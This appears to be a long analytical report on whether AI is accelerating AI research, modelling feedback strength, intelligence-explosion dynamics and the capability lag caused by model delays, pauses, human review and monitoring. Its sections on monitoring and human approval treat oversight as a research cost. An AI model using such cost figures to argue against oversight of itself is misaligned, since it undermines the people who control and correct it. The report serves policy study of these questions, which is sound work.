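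### The overall pace of progress

One could check whether AI is improving faster than it used to, rather than measure the speedup of individual research steps. Anthropic does something like this in its safety rules, which set a threshold where AI compresses two years of progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it.

Later evidence is mixed. IFP's review notes that in Anthropic's own benchmarking, its Mythos models set a new, steeper trend. Epoch AI's independent scores showed no recent acceleration as of August. The independent scores deserve somewhat more weight because they cover the whole industry, while one unusually good model can shift a single company's trend. Any acceleration would show up late, like the effect of the summer pauses.

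AI may be contributing substantially to research even though the pace of progress has been steady. Each year, frontier companies have been doubling or tripling their staff, and the world's stock of AI chips has more than tripled. If progress stays steady while these inputs grow so fast, further advances may be getting harder to find, and AI assistance may be helping to keep progress from slowing. The steady pace rules out only a contribution large enough to outweigh all other factors. A fourfold gain in total research output, sustained for a year, should have shown up in Epoch AI's scores.

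### The gain over the next-best model

Nearly all of these figures compare working with AI to working without it, but a restricted developer loses only the newest model's advantage over the best model it can still use.

In the ten-day project, going without AI would add three days. Going back to the older model would add only a third of a day, or about 5 per cent. If the newest model also halved the time for planning and analysis, and the older one could not do those steps, going back would add nearly two days. Losing the newest model therefore slows research much more when it can do steps that the older one could not than when it only does the same work slightly faster.

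Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough way to put a number on this. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with its coding agent Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. The later model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. If research productivity rises by the same proportion *u* with each point, the gain over 16 points is

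(1 + *u*)¹⁶ = 4,

so *u* = 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. On this estimate, a company that withheld Opus 4.8 from its researchers and gave them Opus 4.7 would forgo a gain of 9 per cent, even though AI as a whole had quadrupled their output.

Cunningham and colleagues think 9 per cent is probably too high, because the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate and covers only the work of people. Research also needs chips to run experiments, and the number of chips does not quadruple when researchers become four times as productive.

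They argue that, in a company that spends its money efficiently, each input's share of spending shows how strongly research depends on it. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, if researchers got four times as much done, total research would rise by a factor of about 1.6 (the cube root of 4), or 3 per cent per ECI point.

The estimate could also be too low. It spreads the gain evenly over the 16 points, but Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to be worth more than earlier ones. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 50 per cent, the last eight would have had to multiply it by 2.7, or add about 13 per cent per point. That would still be below the 15 per cent at which, on their rough calibration, AI progress would start to accelerate by itself. The data are also mismatched, because Anthropic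 asked staff about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Opus 4.8.

The next table shows how much research speed a developer would lose under different assumptions. The first column of figures uses the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll, and the other two use the top and bottom of METR's range for value, each spread over 16 points.

| What the developer gives up | If AI as a whole gives 4× | If it gives 2× | If it gives 1.4× |
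|---|---|---|---|
| All AI assistance | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| A model 5 points better than the alternative | 35% | 19% | 10% |
| A model 3 points better | 23% | 12% | 6% |
| A model 1 point better | 8% | 4% | 2% |

Losing a third of research speed would be serious, but it would happen only if the most generous estimate of AI's value were right and the step between models were unusually large. Mythos Preview was an unusually large step, so a long delay to that model would have slowed research more than the comparison between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 suggests. For a more ordinary step of one to three points, the loss is between 2 and 23 per cent. The lower half of that range is more plausible because the fourfold figure is probably inflated.

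### Comparing one model with the next

The best test would randomly assign research teams either the newest model or the previous one and compare what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues list such a trial among the data they would most like to see. A developer that is phasing in a new model could run one with little extra disruption, since some teams have to wait anyway. Until a developer runs such a trial, only indirect comparisons are available.

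Anthropic tested whether its models pick a better next step than a human researcher, with another Claude model as the judge. According to gentic.news, Claude Opus 4.5 made the better choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. The agents in the open-ended tests lacked this kind of judgement, and a model that improves at it can speed up more than coding. But a better choice might save an hour or a month, so the increase of 13 percentage points can't be converted into research speed.

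METR's two coding trials allow a second comparison. Tasks done with AI took 19 per cent longer than tasks done without it in the first trial, and 18 per cent less time among the developers who returned for the second. Taken at face value, these results imply that developers worked about 45 per cent faster with the newer tools than with those of roughly half a year earlier. The confidence intervals are so wide that the true figure could be far from that, and part of the improvement may come from developers having learned to use the tools better.

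METR's survey provides the most useful comparison, because it concerns value and uses the same question for different dates. The median respondent thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. A year of better models, better tools and more practice therefore raised that value by about 54 per cent. If the gain came at an even rate, a developer whose researchers always used models two months out of date would lose about 7 per cent of their output. This estimate relies on people's memories of how useful AI was a year earlier. It also counts gains from practice as gains from better models, although researchers keep what they have learned when a company withholds its newest model.

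## How strong is the feedback from better models to faster research?

A research setback leads to weaker models, which slow research further. The size of this further slowdown depends on the feedback strength, F, which measures how strongly better methods lead to better models and then to more research. A calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies that F is now about 0.56. At that value, the loop adds to progress but cannot keep speeding it up without more staff or chips. However, the estimate rests on weak figures, and F would probably rise if models took over more of the research.

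### One trip around the loop

The feedback loop starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when better methods cut the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Since 2019, better methods have cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700. By that measure, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Higher efficiency lets a developer train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model does more of the research that leads to still better methods.

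F multiplies three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent:

F = return to research × response of capability to efficiency × response of research effort to capability

Research effort combines the work of staff, the experiments they run and the work of AI models. The return to research is how much efficiency eventually rises when effort increases by 1 per cent, allowing for good ideas getting harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research.

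Suppose staff and chips stay fixed, the return to research is 1, and a developer has just doubled its efficiency. The next doubling will be harder to find, so it will take as long as the last one only if research effort has also doubled. If the better model doubles research effort, F is 1 and progress continues at a constant percentage rate. If it raises effort by less, F is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If it raises effort by more, F is above 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the one before, which is called self-sustaining acceleration.

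The loop still matters when F is below 1. Suppose a developer permanently raised its research effort by 10 per cent through hiring. That alone would eventually make its efficiency about 10 per cent higher. With F at 0.56, the better models would add another 5.6 per cent, then 3.1 per cent, then 1.8 per cent and so on, for a total of roughly 23 per cent (10 divided by 1 − 0.56). The effect of a permanent loss of research effort would grow in the same way.

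### Working out 0.56

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. They assume efficiency triples each year, based on a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They assume research effort also triples, because staff numbers and the world's stock of AI chips have been growing at roughly the same rate. The return is then ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

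In Epoch AI's data, a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or by 4.5 points when it doubles. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a method that halves the compute a model needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so they use the same 6.5 figure to estimate how much efficiency gains raise capability.

Nobody has measured how research effort responds to capability, so they work out what the response would have to be for F to reach 1:

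1 × 6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1

Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point raised research effort by about 15 per cent. The estimate of 9 per cent, based on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, falls short of that. In logarithms it is 0.087 (ln 4 ÷ 16), so

F ≈ 1 × 6.5 × 0.087 ≈ 0.56

A developer that doubles its efficiency gets about 48 per cent more research effort from the better model, but it would need 100 per cent more to keep up its pace.

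### How wrong the inputs could be

Efficiency growth is especially uncertain. Published estimates range from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at frontier scale to tenfold a year for all stages of training. The gain in research effort is also uncertain because it rests on self-reports. The table shows F for different combinations, assuming that research effort still triples each year.

| Gain in research effort over 16 ECI points | Efficiency grows 2.5× a year | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 10× a year |
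|---|---|---|---|
| 4×, with most of the gain in the last eight points | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.67 |
| 4×, spread evenly | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2× | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.6× (staff output up 4×, staff a third of all inputs) | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

F exceeds 1 only if efficiency grows much faster than threefold a year and the fourfold gain applies to all research effort, and both conditions are doubtful. OpenAI's growing use of coding models suggests that research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year, which would mean a lower return to research and a lower F.

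Spending offers a separate check on the strength of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer, which implies that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the model. The effect on total research effort then depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Even with the most favourable figures, that share would have to be at least half to reach the 15 per cent threshold. At a share of 10 per cent, F would be between 0.1 and 0.2. Companies do not publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

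Research effort will also likely become more responsive to capability. GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4 helped researchers far more than GPT-2's improvements on GPT-1 had. In a note for METR, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. An F of 0.56 is therefore a reasonable guess for the recent past, but a poor guide to a period when models do most of the research.

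### If AI did all the research

With full automation, a developer that halved the computing power needed to run each AI researcher could run twice as many on the same chips. Research labour would grow in proportion to efficiency, so F would equal the return to research.

Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for that return, which are Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates based on historical progress in three subfields of AI research. If the return stayed at this level and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

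The calculation uses two quantities. The first, λ, measures how much the pace of discovery rises with more research labour. The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The return to research is λ divided by β, and the growth rate of efficiency changes with the level of efficiency, *A*, as

growth rate ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

The averages across the three subfields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency therefore raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with the recent rate, nine doublings take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

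The timing depends on λ as well as the return. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of discovery. Other models of this loop cap λ at 1, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and the same return of about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

The return could also be below 1. The 90 per cent credible intervals for the three subfields start at 0.38, 0.73 and 1.07, so two of them include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research labour, and their data came from years when computing power was growing quickly. If that growth made some of the discoveries possible, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. On the other hand, most estimates of this kind leave out improvements made after pretraining,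 which would make them too low. The central estimates make acceleration after full automation plausible, but they do not establish it.

### A large jump with F below 1

Full automation could also greatly speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, because it would add so many researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while frontier companies now employ thousands of people. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

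Suppose that duplicated work and a shortage of experiments meant this workforce made research only eight times as fast. Suppose also that F is 0.8 (λ is 0.8 and β is 1). Research would be fastest on the first day and then slow by about 13 per cent with every doubling of efficiency.

| Doublings of efficiency since automation | Pace relative to before automation | Months taken | Months the same progress would have taken before |
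|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8× | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4× | 4 | 23 |
| 10 | 2× | 12 | 45 |
| 15 | 1× | 28 | 68 |

The developer would make nearly four years of progress in the first year, even though its research kept slowing down. Delaying a model that completed the automation of research would therefore lose the developer far more progress than delaying an ordinary new model, whatever the value of F.

In practice, the speedup would probably come in stages. If earlier models had already made research four times as fast, automating the remaining tasks would only double its speed, and researchers would already have made some of the easier discoveries.

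### Computing power for experiments

Even a very large AI workforce has to test its ideas, and tests need chips. Additional AI researchers will keep speeding up the work if careful thought can replace some experiments, but they will mostly wait for chips if every idea needs its own large experiment.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and chips between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so if it can easily replace staff, companies should have used much more of it per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. If it is above 1, AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, the chips eventually limit progress however many researchers there are.

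Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that a limited supply of chips would not stop the feedback loop. But this model doesn't account for the growth of frontier models, which may make useful experiments require more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. With a fixed supply of chips, F would then fall towards zero as AI labour became plentiful.

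The data are too poor to decide between the two models. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages. They also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They warn that if this ratio has changed over time, the result for frontier experiments could be badly wrong. A later estimate from Epoch AI suggests that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of experiments, but the gap between them shows that outsiders know little about this ratio.

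Smaller experiments might ease the shortage of chips. Researchers already use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict the results of large ones. If they could rely on runs a thousandth of the size, they could test a thousand times as many ideas on the same chips. However, a single improvement of this kind would only raise the limit that chips place on research. To remove that limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones.

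The number of chips also grows. Revenue from better models pays for more chips and data, which creates a second, slower feedback loop. A developer whose researchers mostly wait for experiments loses less by restricting its newest model, because faster coding does not shorten the wait.

### Methods that need larger training runs

Some methods, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose research Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that pretraining efficiency grew about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. A developer that stopped adding chips might therefore get much less from new methods than past progress suggests.

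Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. With compute at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more chips. If real methods behaved even partly like this, both the figure of 6.5 and the returns that Ho and Whitfill estimated would be too high for a developer with a fixed number of chips.

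But developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were looking for them. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so developers have little reason to search for methods that work best in small runs. Academic researchers, who have fewer chips, already do some of this work, and AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might do much more. No frontier developer has yet had to work with a fixed supply for long, so nobody knows how much those researchers would find.

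### Training data

AI models have learned mostly from text on the internet and from examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for models that are better than they are.

In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by having a model attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of its answers. Much of AI research allows the same approach. But in biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

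Limited data could hold back some capabilities more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the feedback loop to continue. A developer could speed up its search for better algorithms while its models made ordinary progress in medicine or law. But if the research also needed judgement that models cannot learn from automatic checks, the loop would slow.

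### Tasks that models cannot do

Most models of this feedback loop assume that many weak researchers are equivalent to one strong one. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finding it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, running more copies of an AI model does not help with a task that none of them can do.

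Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. Efficiency, the amount of research AI does per chip on the tasks it can handle, has to improve fast enough, and so does capability, the share of research tasks AI can handle. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, while improving capability alone means the developer has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

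Each condition requires a return above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return at 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations. The result depended mostly on how quickly efficiency grows. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth led to self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

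These results are consistent with an F of 0.56, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop over the past two years, while Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends continued. He also leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments, so 49 per cent is probably too high as an overall estimate.

Uneven automation could also produce a temporary burst of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The computing power needed falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement in the same process would save only 4.5 more units. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

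METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns fell much more slowly, with each 1 per cent of extra speed costing an estimated $2,500 or so. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence about larger research programmes.

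The main reply is that AI models keep learning to do new tasks, and if they learn quickly enough, the tasks left to humans never hold up progress for long. Economic models show that this is possible in principle, but Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

### Lambert's case for steady progress

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models will become central to AI research. But he expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve, because friction uses up more of the benefit as developers add agents and chips.

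He argues that agents are good at improving one measure at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that, in the training after pretraining, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. He compares the current excitement to the excitement over AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of AI models while he was doing his doctorate but never changed his job.

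Lambert also doubts that developers can make good use of thousands of agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some researchers can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. AI managers could assign the tasks instead, but Lambert expects them to have the same difficulty. Copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas, so each additional agent contributes less.

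Lambert adds that people will still decide which projects get expensive computing power, because they are unlikely to let AI systems spend billions of dollars on experiments without supervision. He does not expect this to slow research much, but he expects the effect to remain however good the models become.

These arguments fit the evidence from NanoGPT and the agents' poor judgement in the open-ended research trials, but they are weaker as predictions about future models. Anthropic's tests suggest that models are getting better at choosing the next research step, and a model that learned to manage several goals at once would remove much of the friction Lambert describes.

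The term "straight-line progress" is also ambiguous. A steady rise of 15 ECI points a year is a straight line on Epoch AI's scale. The same progress is exponential on the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, where each ECI point multiplies capability by a fixed amount. Lambert's forecast conflicts with self-sustaining acceleration only if progress does not speed up on either scale.

### The time one round takes

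Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, but a developer has to find a method, train a model with it and put that model to work before seeing any benefit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker, where the sound gets louder in steps because each increase has to travel back through the air before the microphone picks it up.

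In the standard equations, an F above 1 leads to infinite capability at a finite date. Ord shows that this cannot happen if the generation time has a lower limit, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. He discusses an older example in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. If no round could take less than three months, speed would instead eventually double every three months, or grow 16-fold a year.

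Training a frontier model can take three months or more, which makes the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues derive harder to achieve. In their calculation, the ninth doubling of efficiency takes about two weeks. A developer that needed a new training run to benefit from each doubling could not match that pace.

Chan and colleagues list training time among the possible obstacles and suggest two ways around it. Developers can repeatedly improve an existing model through further training, which takes less time than starting again. More efficient methods can also shorten the training run. But a developer that doubles its efficiency has to choose between training an equally good model in half the time and training a better one in the same time. More efficient ways of running models avoid the delay, since a developer can use them immediately to run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues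 say it is unclear how much such workarounds can help.

Ord also argues that measuring the loop over a limited period cannot show how it will end. An F above 1 this year could fall when developers run short of chips or good ideas, and an F below 1 could rise as models learn to do more of the work. He would treat such measurements as weak evidence, and suggests that governments should require companies to report their generation times as well.

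Progress could still be very fast even if generation time had a lower limit. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, developers would make a decade of progress every year.

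## How does the gap between a restricted developer and its rival change over time?

An F of 0.56 describes the progress of one developer. To compare a restricted developer with a rival, we can imagine two developers with the same staff, chips and starting methods, one of which loses a fixed share of its research effort. If inputs from outside the loop stay fixed, the restricted developer takes proportionally longer to reach every level of efficiency, regardless of the strength of the feedback. F determines how large a capability gap that delay produces. The calculations below are this report's own unless the text names a source.

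### The same path at a lower speed

Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, *R* the inputs from outside the loop (such as staff and chips) and τ the share of research effort that the restricted developer gives up. Its efficiency rises at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = (1 − τ) · *R* · *A*^F

The rival follows the same equation with τ = 0. The term *A*^F represents the help researchers get from better models. The equation assumes that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the one before, in line with the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues.

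Rearranging the equation gives the time it takes to raise efficiency from 1 to a higher level *A**:

*t* = 1/((1 − τ)*R*) × ∫ *A*^(−F) d*A*, with the integral running from 1 to *A**

Only the factor in front of the integral contains τ. The integral is the same for both developers, so the restricted one always takes 1/(1 − τ) times as long as its rival to reach any given level. With τ at 10 per cent, it needs 40 months to reach a level its rival reaches in 36.

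The restricted developer's weaker models do not lengthen the delay further, because the two developers have equally good models whenever they are at the same level of efficiency. The same reasoning applies if F changes, for example because AI takes over a new part of research, as long as the change comes at the same level for both developers. Gan (2026) derives a similar result in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using an economic model of competing laboratories. For a given full-speed development time, his formula for a slower laboratory's arrival date does not depend on how strongly capability raises research productivity.

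### What the lag is worth in capability

When F is not 1 and efficiency starts at 1, the solution of the equation is

*A*^(1 − F) = 1 + (1 − F)(1 − τ)*Rt*

With F below 1, the right-hand side keeps growing and the initial 1 matters less and less. The ratio of the restricted developer's efficiency to its rival's therefore settles at

(1 − τ)^(1/(1 − F))

The table shows this ratio for a 10 per cent loss of effort. *R* is 1.1 a year, so the rival's efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year.

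| F | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | Falls towards 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.06 | Rival's efficiency becomes infinite after 4.5 years |

After four years, the restricted developer in every row is where its rival was 4.8 months earlier. Without any feedback, its efficiency is then 8 per cent lower than its rival's. At F = 1.2 it is 94 per cent lower, because the rival is improving so fast by then. That 94 per cent difference is a gap of about 18 points on the ECI, where raising efficiency by a factor of *e* adds about 6.5 points. At today's pace, 18 points is more than a year of progress.

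At F = 1, both developers' efficiency grows exponentially, but the restricted developer's grows 10 per cent more slowly, so the ratio of its efficiency to its rival's falls toward zero. Above 1, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date, after 1/(0.2 × 1.1), or about 4.5, years for the rival and about 5.1 years for the restricted developer. Real efficiency cannot become infinite, but as the rival nears its date, a lag of about six months can turn into an enormous difference in capability.

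Cunningham and colleagues warn that under self-sustaining acceleration, companies with fairly small differences in technical skill could end up with very different capabilities. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that an explosion driven by software alone would by default concentrate power in one country or company.

It would be hard to tell from early results which row of the table applies. After a year, the ratios range only from 0.87 to 0.95, and outsiders cannot measure algorithmic efficiency that precisely. A small gap in the first year is therefore poor evidence that the gap will stay small.

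### When staff and chips keep growing

Holding outside inputs fixed isolates the effect of the feedback. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* similarly keeps computing power constant in a model where AI has already automated AI research. In practice, developers have been adding staff and chips every year, which limits how far a restricted developer falls behind.

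In the equation, efficiency depends on the total input that a developer has accumulated. If inputs triple every year, most of that total comes from recent months. The restricted developer can make up its missing 10 per cent by waiting until the total has grown by 11 per cent, which takes about five weeks. The lag therefore settles at

ln(1/0.9) ÷ ln 3 = 0.096 years, or 35 days

whatever F is. If inputs only doubled each year, it would settle at about 55 days. The ratio of efficiencies still approaches the values in the last column of the table, but it gets there sooner.

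Growing inputs also make an existing lead less valuable. Suppose a developer starts six months ahead of an otherwise equal rival and then gives up 10 per cent of its effort. With fixed inputs, its lead shrinks by a tenth of a month every month, so it stays ahead for five years. If both developers' inputs tripled each year, the rival would overtake it after about 18 months, because the leader's early work, done with much smaller inputs, would soon be a small share of its total.

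Gan's model shows the effect of growing inputs over a shorter period. The period begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. A laboratory that halves the share of its computing power used for research needs 22.1 months.

That is much less than twice as long, for two reasons. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, so halving the compute cuts the pace by only 29 per cent. With a fixed stock of chips, work that would have taken 18 months would take about 25.5. But Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the slower laboratory does its later work with more chips. The 18 months come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

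### After a single pause

A developer that restricts its model once and then returns to full speed loses no more research time after the restriction ends. With fixed inputs, a pause that sets its research back five days leaves it five days behind permanently. F again determines how the percentage gap in efficiency changes. If F is below 1, the gap shrinks because progress slows down. If F is 1, the gap stays the same, and if F is above 1, it grows.

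*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) proves a general version of this for small changes in capability. It compares how much an improvement adds to later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement. The change dies out over successive rounds of development if the first effect is smaller than the second, and grows if it is larger. The ratio of these effects is F in the two-developer equation.

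How quickly a setback fades depends on the pace of progress. If growing inputs keep efficiency tripling each year, a small gap halves in about eight months at F = 0, in 17 months at F = 0.56 and in just over three years at F = 0.8. At F = 1.2, the gap would double in about three years at that pace, and sooner if progress accelerated.

Burtsev also includes a half-year delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. In his equation, this delay lengthens the doubling time at F = 1.2 from about three years to about five. Even with very fast research, the gap could not grow by more than 20 per cent per half-year round, or 44 per cent a year. The explosion in the last row of the table therefore depends on the assumption that better methods help researchers immediately.

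There is a little evidence on whether setbacks fade in practice. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares successive models from the same developers in several categories of capability. After adjusting for each developer's usual strength in a category, a one-point shortfall in the old model predicted a shortfall of only about 0.36 points in the new one. Fading setbacks would produce this pattern, but so would random errors in the scores. The result also concerns weaknesses in particular skills, which a developer can fix by shifting its attention, whereas lost research time is harder to make up.

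### A delay, a review and a pause in figures

The best models have been gaining about 15 ECI points a year, or 1.25 points a month. A developer that holds back every new model for a month therefore always works with a model about 1.25 points weaker than it could. If each point raises research effort by 9 per cent, the loss is

1 − 1/1.09^1.25 ≈ 10 per cent

The average gap is the same whether models improve in steps or steadily. If a model 2.5 points better arrives every two months and the developer holds each one back for a month, its researchers work with a model 2.5 points weaker than the newest one for half of the time, which is an average gap of 1.25 points.

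The eventual gap follows from the definition of F. A shortfall of one point in the model that researchers use leads, in the long run, to a shortfall of F points in the models they build. The restricted developer's researchers are behind by the gap itself, *G*, plus the 1.25 points from the delay, so

*G* = F × (*G* + 1.25)

At F = 0.56, *G* is about 1.6 points, or five to six weeks of progress. In general, the eventual lag is the length of the delay multiplied by F/(1 − F). A one-month delay therefore leads to an eventual lag of less than a month if F is below 0.5 and more if F is above 0.5.

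The gap grows gradually. If efficiency triples each year, the restricted developer is about 0.6 points behind after one year and reaches half of the eventual gap after about 17 months. Anyone judging the policy by its first year could therefore underestimate how far behind the developer will end up.

The fourfold gain behind the 9 per cent figure is probably too high. If AI had only doubled research output over the same 16 ECI points, each point would add 4.4 per cent and F would be 0.28. The restricted developer would then lose about 5 per cent of its research effort from the same one-month delay, and the gap would settle at about 0.5 points, or 12 days. A smaller uplift reduces the loss in two ways, because using an older model slows researchers less and the shortfall in their next model has less effect on later research.

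The gap could also be much larger. If most of the fourfold gain came from the last eight points, F would be 0.8, and the same delay would eventually leave the developer five points, or four months, behind. Most of that gap would take years to appear.

The next table applies this method to other restrictions. It treats repeated two-week pauses as a standing restriction and assumes that staff use a model five points weaker during each pause.

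| Restriction | Effort lost, 4× uplift | Eventual lag, 4× uplift | Effort lost, 2× uplift | Eventual lag, 2× uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour review of every model | 0.4% | 1.3 days | 0.2% | 0.4 days |
| One-month delay to every model | 10% | 39 days | 5% | 12 days |
| Four two-week pauses a year | 5% | 20 days | 3% | 7 days |

Reviewing every model for a day would set a developer back only slightly under any of these assumptions, and by only four days even at F = 0.8. Weeklong reviews would still set it back less than a one-month delay would.

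A single two-week pause reduces research effort by 35 per cent while it lasts, a loss of about five days' research. With a twofold uplift, the loss is slightly less than three days. Losing five days would leave efficiency about 1.5 per cent lower, or roughly a tenth of an ECI point, and at F = 0.56 half of that gap would disappear within a year and a half. If a developer paused four times a year, though, each new loss would come before the previous one had faded, which is why the table shows an eventual lag of 20 days.

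This is not an estimate of what OpenAI lost in August, because its two-week pause also stopped some training, which directly delays the next model.

Monitoring also reduces research effort for as long as it lasts. At F = 0.56, each 1 per cent of effort permanently lost eventually puts a developer three to four days behind. If monitoring as expensive as OpenAI's covered all of a company's AI researchers, the company could run about 17 per cent fewer of them on the same budget. If running them made up a tenth of its research spending, its total effort would fall by about 2 per cent and it would eventually be about a week behind. Monitoring would cost companies more as they spent more of their budgets on AI researchers.

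### Restrictions that weaken the feedback itself

So far we have assumed that the restricted developer loses the same share of its effort at every level of capability. This is reasonable for a fixed delay, because the developer still gets every improvement eventually, but not for a rule that takes away a larger share as models improve.

Human approval could have this effect. Approving an agent's work may cause little delay when each task takes the agent an hour, but much more when each takes a minute. Burtsev accounts for such limits with "operational closure", the share of a potential gain that gets through evaluation, training and deployment to improve later research. Human review and secure computing environments can reduce this share as the amount of AI work grows. In the two-developer equation, that would lower F for the restricted developer.

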